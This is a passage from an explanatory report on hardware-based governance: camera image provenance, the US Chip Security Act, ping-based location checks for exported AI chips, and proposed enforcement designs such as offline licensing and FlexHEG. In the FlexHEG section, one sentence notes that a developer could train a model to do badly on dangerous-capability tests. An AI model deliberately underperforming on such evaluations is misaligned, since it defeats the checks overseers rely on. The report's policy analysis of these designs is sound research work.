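Revoking every certificate also hurts honest photographers. The fault was apparently there from the first day, so a checker that did honor the revocation would have to reject genuine Z6III pictures along with the forgeries. Google's design partly remedies this, because its servers can check how recently a phone received security updates and could refuse new certificates to phones that lack a fix. But its privacy protections probably make it harder to stop a single forger. If someone made one Pixel sign many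 forgeries, investigators who found one forgery could not use its certificate to find the others.

### Who reads the record

Canon has launched its system more cautiously. It began offering the system to news organisations in May 2026, first in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and only for the EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II (Canon 2026). Besides the signing function in the camera, Canon supplies certificates, time-stamps and a way to check an image's history. Like Google and Nikon, it has therefore had to run a certificate service alongside the hardware it sells.

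The record is of little use to the public unless it survives publication. Google's image search and Lens tool can read C2PA records, according to Engadget's *Google Pixel 10 phones will narc on AI-edited images*. No one appears to have published a measurement of how often social media platforms keep or strip the records. When a platform shrinks a photo to save space, leaving the metadata alone isn't enough, because the image no longer matches the signed hash. The platform would have to add its own signed entry explaining the change.

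From 1 January 2027 California will require platforms with more than two million monthly users to detect provenance data and let users inspect it. Where technically feasible, platforms must not knowingly strip the data. GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) reproduces the current text, which extends the ban on stripping to files that users download from a platform. Platforms need not keep or display personal information, and they can ignore data that doesn't follow a widely adopted standard. The duty on platforms starts a year before the duty on cameras, so for that year platforms will depend on AI companies and on manufacturers who sign images voluntarily to supply provenance data.

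According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an early version of AB 853 would have required manufacturers to make secure, hardware-based provenance capture available to other companies' apps. That would have helped people who take pictures inside a messaging app instead of the phone's own camera app. The final law omits this requirement. It also doesn't assign anyone to certify that devices protect their keys, which leaves that work to C2PA's own conformance programme. Platforms must tell users whether an image has a digital signature, but the law doesn't expressly require them to check whether the manufacturer has revoked the certificate behind it.

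## The case for checking location with chips already in use

Some members of the US Congress want reliable evidence of where each exported AI chip is, whatever it is computing. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee, introduced their bill, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025. Representatives Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and John Moolenaar backed a version in the House.

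The sponsors argue that smugglers are getting restricted chips into China in large numbers, and that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export rules, cannot keep up. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs already hold a secret key and can sign messages with it. If each chip signed replies to servers at known locations, the time a reply took would show roughly how far away the chip was. NVIDIA could add this check with a firmware or software update, without changing the hardware or revealing what the chip computes.

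Foster, an Illinois Democrat, says NVIDIA representatives agreed in technical discussions that chip tracking is feasible, telling him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to MIT Technology Review, which had interviewed Foster. His account is plausible, though. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) reports that NVIDIA had already built optional location software, at first for its Blackwell chips. At the time, its trade association was calling mandatory tracking "potentially infeasible".

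Much of the technical case comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Its 2024 study, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, concluded that a software-only check was feasible and relatively cheap. The study describes the check as a way for owners to prove claims about their chips, and argues that catching individual smugglers would reduce the need for export bans on whole countries. The bill's sponsors similarly said that countries whose chips carry the check might get larger shipments with less paperwork.

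### How much smuggling there is

In May 2025, Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of the company's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts that on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that, regretfully, he did believe smugglers were moving computers containing NVIDIA chips.

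Nobody knows how many AI chips have been smuggled. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, which set a minimum. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview from October 2026, that the true figure is twice the known amount if investigators have found half the smuggling, and ten times if they have found a tenth. Tavenner quotes one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

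US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting NVIDIA chips worth $2.5 billion to a company that was sending them on to China, according to Epoch AI, a research group that uses such evidence in simulations to estimate the total diverted. Epoch AI also cites Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that seems to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported. A location check is well suited to a dispute like Megaspeed's because it would test whether each missing chip responds from Malaysia.

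Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A sixfold difference is hard to explain by the ordinary reasons two countries' customs figures often disagree, such as different product categories. Southeast Asia is not the only smuggling route. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, a study for the investigative non-profit C4ADS, also used Chinese government records to identify purchases by universities.

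Chips are fairly easy to smuggle because each one may pass from NVIDIA to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and any of them can divert it. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told the news site Transformer that a shell company in a third country usually imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears (*Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, argues that the bureau can't police this without some automatic way of seeing where chips are. The evidence supports that argument, even though estimates of the scale of smuggling could be several times too high or too low.

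### How a ping limits a chip's distance

GPS signals often don't reach the inside of a data centre, and IAPS notes that someone can fake them for about $200. Other methods look up nearby phone masts, wifi routers or internet addresses, but owners can falsify those too. Timing how long a signal takes to travel is much less precise. IAPS gives a range of about 10 to 1,000 km, compared with a few metres for GPS at its best. But timing is harder to fake because no signal can travel faster than light.

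An unsigned implementation outline, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, builds on the IAPS study and describes the procedure. The operator first rents servers, called landmarks, in data centres whose positions it can confirm. The owner of the AI chips opens the site's firewall to the landmarks. Most GPUs can't run the exchange by themselves, so the CPU in the chip's host server connects to one landmark, which passes the host server's address to other landmarks near the chip's supposed location.

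Each landmark sends a new random number as a challenge and starts a clock. The ordinary processor passes the number to the GPU, the GPU signs it with its private key, and the processor sends the signature back. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the certificate issued at the factory. Without a new number each time, an owner could record some signed replies, ship the chip to China and leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to play them back. The landmark repeats the measurement, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest time, since congestion probably delayed the others.

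Suppose a landmark in Singapore measures a round trip of 12 milliseconds. The signal has covered the distance twice, so:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a 12-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 200 × 12 ÷ 2 = 1,200 km of Singapore. That limit assumes the signal went by fibre all the way, and an owner's radio or satellite links might be faster. No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, so the chip must be within 1,800 km whatever link the owner uses. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, so under either limit the chip isn't there.

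The chip could still be in Malaysia, Thailand or southern Vietnam. The system needs more landmarks to tell these places apart. Each landmark gives a circle that contains the chip, so the chip must be where all the circles overlap. According to IAPS, finding a chip anywhere in the world is hard and leaves several questions open, but showing that a chip is not in a forbidden country is easier. IAPS thinks chip companies should probably add that second function as soon as possible.

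Even ruling out a forbidden territory is difficult near its border. If a landmark is 150 km from the territory, the chip's reply must arrive within one millisecond to rule the territory out, assuming signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. That millisecond includes the time the chip spends signing. The outline therefore recommends especially dense landmarks around Taiwan and South Korea. It cites research that used 80 landmarks to locate machines in Europe with a median error below 100 km, but Europe has dense and direct networks. In places with poorer infrastructure, internet providers sometimes route domestic traffic through another country, which makes a nearby chip look far away.

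### Why a chip can look farther away but not nearer

An owner can always delay a chip's reply. If the chip in the example waited another 10 milliseconds before answering, the round trip would take 22 milliseconds and the limits would grow to 2,200 km through fibre and 3,300 km in a vacuum. Both circles would then include part of China. The delay makes the chip's position less certain, which doesn't help an owner who has to show that it is still in Malaysia. A virtual private network, which disguises an internet address by sending traffic through another computer, has the same effect because the detour takes time. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that slowed replies would produce a suspiciously wide area.

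This works only if the rule makes the owner responsible for proving where the chip is. If officials had to prove that a chip was in China, any owner could defeat them by adding delay. The software also has to treat each measurement as an upper limit on the chip's distance from a landmark. If it instead looked for the single point that best fitted all the delays, an owner could push that point towards a chosen place by slowing the replies to some landmarks and not others.

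Honest owners can have slow connections too, so the outline proposes repeating the measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the suspicious readings persist.

There are two ways around the basic logic. One exploits how landmarks convert time into distance. Cables bend and routers add delays, so a 12-millisecond round trip usually means a distance much shorter than 1,200 km. The outline therefore has landmarks ping one another and fit a curve that covers about 95% of the distances they observe for each delay. This produces smaller circles, but they show how far a signal normally travels in that time rather than the farthest it could travel. If the curve gives 700 km, an owner with "dark fibre", a private cable without the public internet's detours and queues, could keep a chip 1,100 km away and still pass. IAPS considers this a real weakness against well-equipped adversaries.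 The operator can remove it by using the vacuum limit, but this makes the circles much larger.

The other way to cheat the check is to copy the chip's private key to a stand-in device, which could then answer from Malaysia quickly enough to pass. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by its key. Their prototype recognised GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

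### Why the check needs a register

A successful ping shows that a chip is within a certain distance of Singapore. Officials also need to know where that chip is supposed to be. IAPS suggests a central register that lists each chip's identifier, the company that bought it and the place or country where it is in use. Mobile networks do something similar when they check a phone's identity number against a list of stolen phones before letting it connect.

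The register matters most for chips that don't respond to location checks. A smuggler can most simply evade the checks by unplugging the chips and never connecting them to a landmark again, and landmarks alone can't reveal that a chip is missing if it has never connected to one. In the case of the smuggler who fooled the inspectors in Malaysia, a register would have let officials see that 2,400 chips from a single order had stopped responding at about the same time. They would also have known which reseller supplied the chips and roughly when they left, but not where they went.

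Somebody has to keep the register up to date as owners resell, repair and scrap their chips. If each owner is responsible for this, the system depends on smugglers reporting themselves. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen (September 2026), therefore recommends making one body responsible for knowing where every chip should be, even after several sales. That body could be the bureau, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

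### The Chip Security Act from May 2025 to December 2026

Under the original version of the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act*, the Commerce Secretary would have 180 days after the law took effect to require location verification on every AI chip covered by the export rules before anyone exported it, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country. The bill allowed any method that verified location, whether it used software, firmware, hardware or some physical measure.

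By August 2025 the sponsors of the Chip Security Act had set a one-year deadline in an amendment to the annual defence bill (US House of Representatives, 2025). In July 2025 industry groups had written to Congress to ask for a feasibility review first. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a longer version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a supporter with no legal training, quotes that version's main provisions.

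| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first checks | 180 days | One year |
| What the check must show | The chip's location | Whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" |
| Deadline for the reporting duty | 180 days | One year |
| What triggers a report | Credible information about a move, a diversion or tampering | Any failure to confirm that the chip is free of diversion, including signs of tampering |
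| Study of stronger mechanisms | Due in one year | Due in two years |
| After the study | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate within two years | Commerce may require them within two years |
| Register of chips and users | Optional | Optional |

The committee's version pushed back the dates, as Rehman complains, and stronger mechanisms might now take four years to arrive instead of three, but it also toughened the reporting duty. The first version didn't require a company to report that its chips had stopped responding. Now the company must report whenever the check fails to confirm that a chip has stayed away from prohibited users, after a reasonable time for repairs. An owner who unplugs a chip or slows its replies would therefore trigger a report, as a ping-based system requires.

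The committee's list of methods is looser. According to Newsroom America, the Commerce Department would choose among site inspections, company attestations and pings. "Attestation" here presumably means a company's written assurance, not the signed report that a chip produces. The inspections are "periodic", and Rehman objects that an owner who can predict the date can bring the chips back in time.

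Another addition concerns kill switches, which let someone disable a chip remotely. The original text didn't mention them, and even told the Commerce Department to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. Supporters now quote a clause saying that the Act may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". In *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, they conclude that the Act explicitly forbids such mechanisms. But the quoted words only prevent officials from using the Act to demand a kill switch, and don't stop a manufacturer from installing one.

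The bill then became part of the negotiations over the defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. A June 2026 amendment from the US House of Representatives (2026) starts with an assessment of possible mechanisms and of incentives for companies to adopt them, and calls only for a report to Congress at that stage. It also refers to illegally "accessed" chips as well as diverted ones, apparently to cover remote use. By July the Senate's version was expected to include the Chip Security Act and two other export bills, according to Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).

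On 8 December 2026, House and Senate negotiators released their joint text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (US House of Representatives, 2026). It includes the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act, which deals with chipmaking equipment. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the text went to the House Rules Committee on 9 December, with final votes in both chambers to follow. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the export measures within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

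As of 9 December, the Act was close to becoming law. If it passes with the committee's deadlines and the President signs it in December, the first checks will be due by December 2027. If the negotiators followed the June amendment instead, the government will begin with a study.

### The duty as a list of engineering tasks

The committee's version calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. That wording more or less rules out waiting for newly designed chips, because major design changes take two or three years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a later IAPS guide by Avellar, describes checks that companies could have in place in about a year. If the Commerce Department chose pings, somebody would have to supply each of the following.

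| Requirement | Who would supply it | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| A private key that stays inside the chip | Chip designer | Already in the H100's fuses |
| Code that signs a fresh number quickly and at a steady speed | Chip designer | Demonstrated on H100s |
| Server software that relays the reply but cannot sign it | Chip designer and server owner | Existing drivers, with changes |
| A route through the site's firewall | Server owner | Closed by default at most sites |
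| Landmarks in known places | Operator of the system | Rentable from cloud companies |
| A register that follows each chip through resale and repair | Commerce Department or another central body | Optional under the Act |
| A definition of failure and a time limit for repairs | Commerce Department | Left to a later rule |

Each extra millisecond a chip takes to sign adds 100 km to the fibre limit and 150 km to the vacuum limit. A chip that took 20 milliseconds would appear up to 3,000 km farther away than it is, so the Singapore landmark could not rule out that it was in China. The operator could subtract a standard signing time, but an owner who found a way to sign faster could then make the chip appear closer than it is, by the distance corresponding to the time saved.

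The chip and its firmware handle only the first two or three tasks, and supporters are right that these are modest. Transformer reports that the H100 demonstration ran its landmarks on Google's ordinary cloud service. Some data centres have no internet connection, for security reasons, and would need inspections whatever their chips can do. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites this as a reason to allow more than one method.

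The duty also applies only when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so it doesn't cover every chip already in use. A firmware update could reach an H100 that has been in Johor since 2024, but this part of the Act would not require the owner to install it until the chip next changed hands or crossed a border, which a smuggler is unlikely to report.

### What CSET found, and why its costs are higher

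CSET's report, the most thorough test of the case so far, moderately supports it. Feldgoise and his colleagues assessed whether physical inspections, inspections by post and by video, inventory software, and the various forms of geolocation were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The rest fell short on security, and some on accuracy or verifiability as well. A company's written assurance is not among the methods that passed, so the committee's list of options appears to include one that CSET's test would exclude.

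The team simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips pings and inspections would find per dollar. Inspections never found more than pings. This makes sense because an inspector has to travel to every site, while a landmark can check thousands of chips remotely. But the result depends on the model's assumptions about how often a ping catches a real smuggler. CSET wants pings to generate leads and inspectors to follow them up. It would let companies try different methods at first, and would have a certified third party run the landmarks, since a chip seller has little reason to look hard for its own missing products.

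CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", while IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. They probably differ mostly because they were costing different things. The 2024 estimate covered only showing that chips are outside a forbidden country, which a few landmarks can do. A later IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, allows for 100 to 500 new servers near major data centres at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. At that rate, $1 million would pay for about 13 servers for three years.

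Neither figure seems to include much for staff. CSET's system needs people to run the register, find out why a chip has stopped reporting and visit the site. If a million chips were on the register and 1% stopped reporting in a given month because of repairs, moves or network faults, officials would have 10,000 cases to check, most of them innocent. The bureau is already short of staff. Even so, the sums are small compared with the trade they are meant to protect. $12.5 million is 0.5% of the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case.

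The more serious doubt is whether the checks would achieve enough to justify the money. CSET warns that location checks have significant shortcomings, which limit their net value and have received too little attention in the debate. Feldgoise says the checks would deter some smugglers by making them spend money on evasion, but that nobody can know how many. A ping also detects diversion only after it has happened. By the time the chips stop responding, the shell company may have vanished, and the Act gives nobody a way to turn the chips off. Officials would still have a better chance of stopping the next order from the same reseller.

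Engineers have suggested a less intrusive check, in which servers confirm that the servers usually near them are still nearby. One engineer said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that a thief would then have to move the whole group. This might catch someone who removes a few servers from a large site, but it would not have flagged the 2,400 chips in Malaysia, because the smuggler took all of them.

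Smuggling is also only part of the problem the sponsors want to solve. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and remotely used chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Location checks can help only with the smuggled ones. When Alibaba rents NVIDIA servers from Megaspeed in Southeast Asia, the chips can answer every ping on time because they are where they are registered to be.

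## The case for building enforcement into new chips

A location check can reveal that a chip has gone missing, but it doesn't stop whoever has the chip from using it. Some researchers therefore want designers to build AI chips that stop, slow down or reject certain jobs when a rule requires it, whether or not the owner cooperates.

In a 2024 report for CNAS, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers argued that export bans have to be very broad to work, and that broad bans hurt American chip companies, risk alienating friendly countries and still don't stop smuggling. If the chips could enforce a rule, officials could aim it at particular users instead. They also thought the need for strong controls could become urgent within several years, which is about how long new hardware takes to design and distribute. They wanted governments to require the enforcement features soon and decide later whether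 to use them.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that engineers can't predict which rules governments will want, so they should develop tools now for governments and AI companies to use or ignore later. Meanwhile, the stock of chips that can't enforce rules keeps growing.

The most ambitious argument is that chips could help verify and enforce treaties between rival states. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, expect states to resist restricting their own AI projects without credible assurance that their rivals are doing the same. Inspectors thorough enough to give that assurance would see military and commercial secrets, and inspectors trusted by every major power would be very hard to find. A chip whose design all sides had examined could give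 the same assurance while reporting only whether its user had complied. They want chips to be able to enforce the rules as well as prove compliance, because the threat of punishment doesn't deter everyone. A terrorist group may be indifferent to punishment, and a powerful state can resist it.

Proponents admit that the dangers they have in mind are speculative to varying degrees. They want to build the controls now so that they are available if needed later. The case therefore depends on how much the controls cost to build in and whether they are harmless while unused.

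Chip companies have little reason to pay for that option themselves. A later paper from the same think tank, CNAS (2024), suggested that the Commerce Department define a set of hardware features and exempt chips that have them from new export restrictions. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, similarly proposed extending the restrictions only to less secure chips.

### Offline licensing

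Officials can't reliably switch off a smuggled chip by sending it a signal, because the smuggler can keep it off the internet and shield it from radio. An offline licence avoids this problem by making the chip stop working unless it keeps receiving permission to run.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, describes a deliberately simple version. The licence is a small file containing the identity number of one chip, a serial number for the licence itself, and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs the file with a private key, and the chip's firmware contains the matching public key. The file can reach the chip by any route, including a USB stick. The chip then does the following:

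1. After secure boot, it looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the signature is valid, that the identity number is its own, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, and that the allowance is reasonable.
3. If the licence passes, the chip records the serial number, so the owner can't use the licence again, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

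Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles. An H100 runs at a little under two billion cycles a second, so the licence would last about a week of continuous use. A chip that counts cycles doesn't need a trustworthy clock, but it keeps its allowance while idle, and its owner could hoard unused licences. The regulator could respond by issuing more licences only after receiving an attestation that the chip has used its old ones.

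Recording used licences securely is difficult. If the record were in ordinary flash memory, an owner could restore an earlier copy and reuse a licence. Petrie suggests burning spare fuses instead, but thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence used one bit, 100 bits would last less than two years with weekly licences, and each licence would have to last at least 18 days to cover five years. The chip also loses any unused allowance when it powers off, so every restart uses another licence and another bit. Alternatively, the chip could generate a new random request at each start for the regulator to sign. It would then need no record, but it couldn't work until the regulator replied.

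In Petrie's version, an unlicensed chip refuses all computation. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, had also proposed licensing in 2024. O'Gara and colleagues say that a chip with an expired licence could shut down or run at reduced capacity. Reduced capacity would let an owner keep testing and maintaining machines during a dispute, but it would have to be very low, because even at 1% of normal speed, 10,000 unlicensed H100s would have the arithmetic power of 100 licensed ones.

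The H100 seems to have the main hardware needed for a basic licensing scheme: secure boot, a unique identity and protection against returning to older firmware. NVIDIA could therefore probably add the scheme through firmware alone. Petrie thinks this would be simpler than NVIDIA's 2021 limits on cryptocurrency mining, because the chip wouldn't have to detect the type of job it was running. New chips could ship with the licensing firmware installed. Owners of older chips could decline the update, so Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases.

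The closest commercial equivalent to an operating licence is Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip. It shows that a manufacturer can sell hardware that depends on a licence. But Intel's licences add functions to a processor that presumably still works without them. An operating licence only preserves what the owner has already paid for, so the owner has a much stronger motive to defeat it. Delivering licences is less of a problem, because NVIDIA already has a procedure for sites with no connection to its licensing portal, in which an administrator downloads software licences elsewhere and uploads them by hand.

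### Disabling a chip by location

A licence can turn the location check into a location limit, sometimes called geolocking. A licence server could renew a chip's permission only if the chip had recently responded to a nearby landmark quickly enough. Petrie and colleagues describe a similar restriction, in which chips stop if they can't be shown to be near a trusted landmark.

The 2,400 chips that a smuggler moved from Malaysia to China would then have worked only until their licences ran out. A chip with a week's allowance and three spare licences could still run full-time for about a month. Officials would therefore want short licences and few spares, while honest owners who worry about network failures would want the opposite.

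Tying location checks to a chip's licence also makes mistakes more harmful. Somebody has to investigate a chip that fails an ordinary location check, but a chip that fails a check tied to its licence may stop working. If 1% of a million chips failed each month, officials would have 10,000 mostly innocent cases to check, and with licence checks all 10,000 chips could stop. Officials could reduce the damage by issuing a short licence extension while they investigated, and by accepting an inspector's report from data centres with no internet connection. The Chip Security Act, as its supporters quote it, would not require any of this.

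### Fast links for an approved group

RAND's "fixed set" design leaves every chip running but limits which other chips it can exchange data with quickly. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, whereas a chip answering users' questions sends out little more than text. The manufacturer would therefore assemble chips into groups, or pods, with full-speed connections inside each pod and only a very slow connection to anything outside. A customer could run models on a pod but would struggle to combine many pods into a training cluster.

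Training a model across pods takes far more bandwidth than sending text to users. As a rough example, suppose that two pods are training copies of a model with 100 billion parameters and have to exchange an update of two bytes per parameter, or 200 GB. At 40 GB/s, the rate DeepSeek's engineers got from each network card, the transfer takes five seconds. At 0.1 GB/s, it takes more than half an hour. But sending 50 bytes of text a second to each of 100,000 people would use only 0.005 GB/s. The 2022 export limit left the H800 with links fast enough for DeepSeek to train on. A fixed set could therefore be much stricter than that limit and still hardly affect a chatbot.

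To enforce the limit, the chips could encrypt everything they send and share the keys only within the approved group. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate what this would cost an H100. They assume 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate each byte, a link speed of 900 GB/s and 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second:

(900 × 10^9 × 75) ÷ (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3.4%

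Estimated the same way, encrypting the slower connection to the server's main processor would take about 0.5% of the chip's arithmetic capacity, and encrypting all the chip's memory traffic would take about 11%. Dedicated circuits might reduce these figures. Blackwell chips already encrypt the fast links, so NVIDIA has built part of the necessary silicon for its own customers. The firmware would still need a rule to reject any group of chips that an authorised body had not approved.

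Chips in large clusters fail often, and replacing them is awkward if the set of chips that can work together is fixed at the factory. O'Gara and colleagues describe an alternative in which each chip verifies the identity of the chips it communicates with and limits their number. A regulator can raise or lower the limit with a signed message. They don't know whether anyone can build a remotely adjustable limit that a moderately well-resourced owner couldn't bypass.

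Changes in training methods could cause more problems for both versions. Developers want to train models across several distant sites, and researchers keep finding ways to do it with less communication. If two pods had to exchange updates only once a day, a half-hour transfer would barely slow training. O'Gara and colleagues expect licensing to be less vulnerable to these changes because it can stop a chip regardless of how the chip is connected.

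### Ten thousand off-switches on one chip

If firmware checks the licence in only one place, an owner who defeats that check can use the whole chip without a licence. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip instead. Each block would do its own check and control something the chip needs to work.

Each block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. A small circuit in each block generates a nonce, a random number used once, and the chip's owner sends the nonces from all the blocks to whoever authorises the chip. The authoriser signs them and sends back the licences. Each block checks its licence against a public key that the manufacturer wired permanently into the circuit, then increases its allowance. Every operation the block performs reduces the allowance by one.

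At zero, the block stops doing its share of the chip's ordinary work, which might be adding numbers or something as small as sending data left if an address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. When many such jobs go undone, the chip's results are useless. The blocks contain no secret for a thief to extract, because the private key stays with the authoriser.

The circuit that verifies a signature needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random-number generator needs fewer than 100 gates, and Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for the whole block. For 10,000 blocks:

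10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion transistors in an H100 = 0.5%

This estimate treats the blocks' share of the transistors as their share of the area, and it omits the wiring that would carry nonces and licences around the chip. Petrie accepts that thousands of blocks could complicate the physical layout. Even if the true area were several times larger, it would still be a small part of the chip.

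Running the system would be more of a burden. Petrie assumes a million chips and two licences a day for each block when calculating how likely a nonce is to repeat. At 10,000 blocks per chip, the authoriser would have to sign 20 billion nonces a day, or about 230,000 a second. Computers can do this, but the signing keys would be in constant use, which makes them harder to protect than keys in a vault. Each chip would send only about 160 kilobytes of nonces per renewal, but a company that keeps its data centre offline might worry that random-looking numbers leaving the building could conceal stolen information.

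Petrie also suggests mixing several kinds of block, in case one relies on cryptography that somebody later breaks. One kind uses no cryptography. It shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and each licence has to reveal 50 that the block chooses at random. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half the bits and have to guess about 25 of the next 50. With a one-second delay after each guess, finding the right combination would take about a year.

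No firmware update could add these blocks to an existing chip. The design exists only on paper, but engineers have built circuits similar to each of its main components.

### A guarantee processor with rules that can change

Licences and off-switches are suited to deciding whether a chip may run at all. A treaty might need more selective rules, such as one that allows large training runs only if the developer performs certain safety tests along the way. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which David "davidad" Dalrymple conceived, is designed to enforce such rules. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) required that nobody be able to bypass a FlexHEG's checks without permanently disabling the chip, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

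A FlexHEG device puts the AI chip in a protective enclosure with a second, much smaller chip called the guarantee processor. In the strongest version, all data and instructions pass through the guarantee processor on their way in or out. The processor's design would be open source, so that rival governments could inspect it and compare it with samples from the factory. NVIDIA is unlikely to publish the full design of a GPU, but publishing the design of a small separate processor needn't reveal any of the company's secrets.

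Suppose a rule limits how many chips may take part in one training run. The operator first declares which chips will exchange data. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the chips on the list and, if the rule requires it, requests approval for them from an outside authority. It then creates a temporary key for its outgoing data and sends that key only to the approved chips. Any chip left off the list can't read the data it receives. A FlexHEG can thus reproduce a fixed set in software, and a later update could change the size of the group.

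Other rules could stop training if a model scored above a limit on a test of dangerous abilities, or require several countries to approve a very large run. Many of these rules require the processor to determine what the chip has computed, which is itself a difficult problem. Petrie and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to make tests of dangerous abilities robust against a developer who trains a model to do badly on them.

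The guarantee processor accepts a new rule only if enough of the authorised parties have signed it. For example, five governments might each hold a key, and any four could change the rules. Adjusting a number within an agreed range might need fewer signatures than replacing the whole system. An owner could still ignore an update, so Petrie and Aarne combine the rules with offline licences. Each licence specifies the oldest version of the rules that the chip may use, and a chip without a current licence stops working. If licences lasted three months, an owner could delay a new rule for about that long.

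If sensors in the enclosure detected an attempt to open it, they would trigger a wipe of the chip's keys. Some versions would also destroy the AI chip, for instance by discharging capacitors into it. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism entirely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. The enclosure also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from a single Blackwell chip.

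Designers could build the guarantee processor into the AI chip or its circuit board. For a quicker version, Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network card, which already handles traffic between servers and which some data-centre companies design themselves. But traffic on the fast links inside a rack doesn't pass through the network card. In a 72-GPU system, the card would presumably have to monitor most of the traffic by reading the GPUs' memory, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify those readings.

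Little working hardware exists. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes detailed measurements of a chip's power use, but measuring power is very different from controlling what the chip does. In April 2026, Ansari classed the guarantee processor and the embedded off-switches as technically plausible ways to meter computation that lack working prototypes. Policy writers are nevertheless already relying on the idea. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, proposes FlexHEG-style checks as part of an alternative to restricting AI models that anyone can download.

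| Design | Silicon | Firmware | Other software | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Probably no change for a basic version on the H100 | Checks licences, counts cycles, stops the chip | A service that issues licences | Security features in products; licensing scheme on paper |
| Fixed set | Encrypted fast links and a slow outside connection | Accepts only approved groups | Cluster tools that handle limits and replacements | Encryption in products; group limit on paper |
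| Embedded off-switches | Thousands of new blocks | Collects nonces and distributes licences | A very busy signing service | Paper |
| FlexHEG | A guarantee processor and an enclosure | Checks rules and accepts authorised updates | Tools for describing jobs and approving rules | A power-measuring prototype; the rest on paper |

### Lost speed, accidental shutdowns and outdated rules

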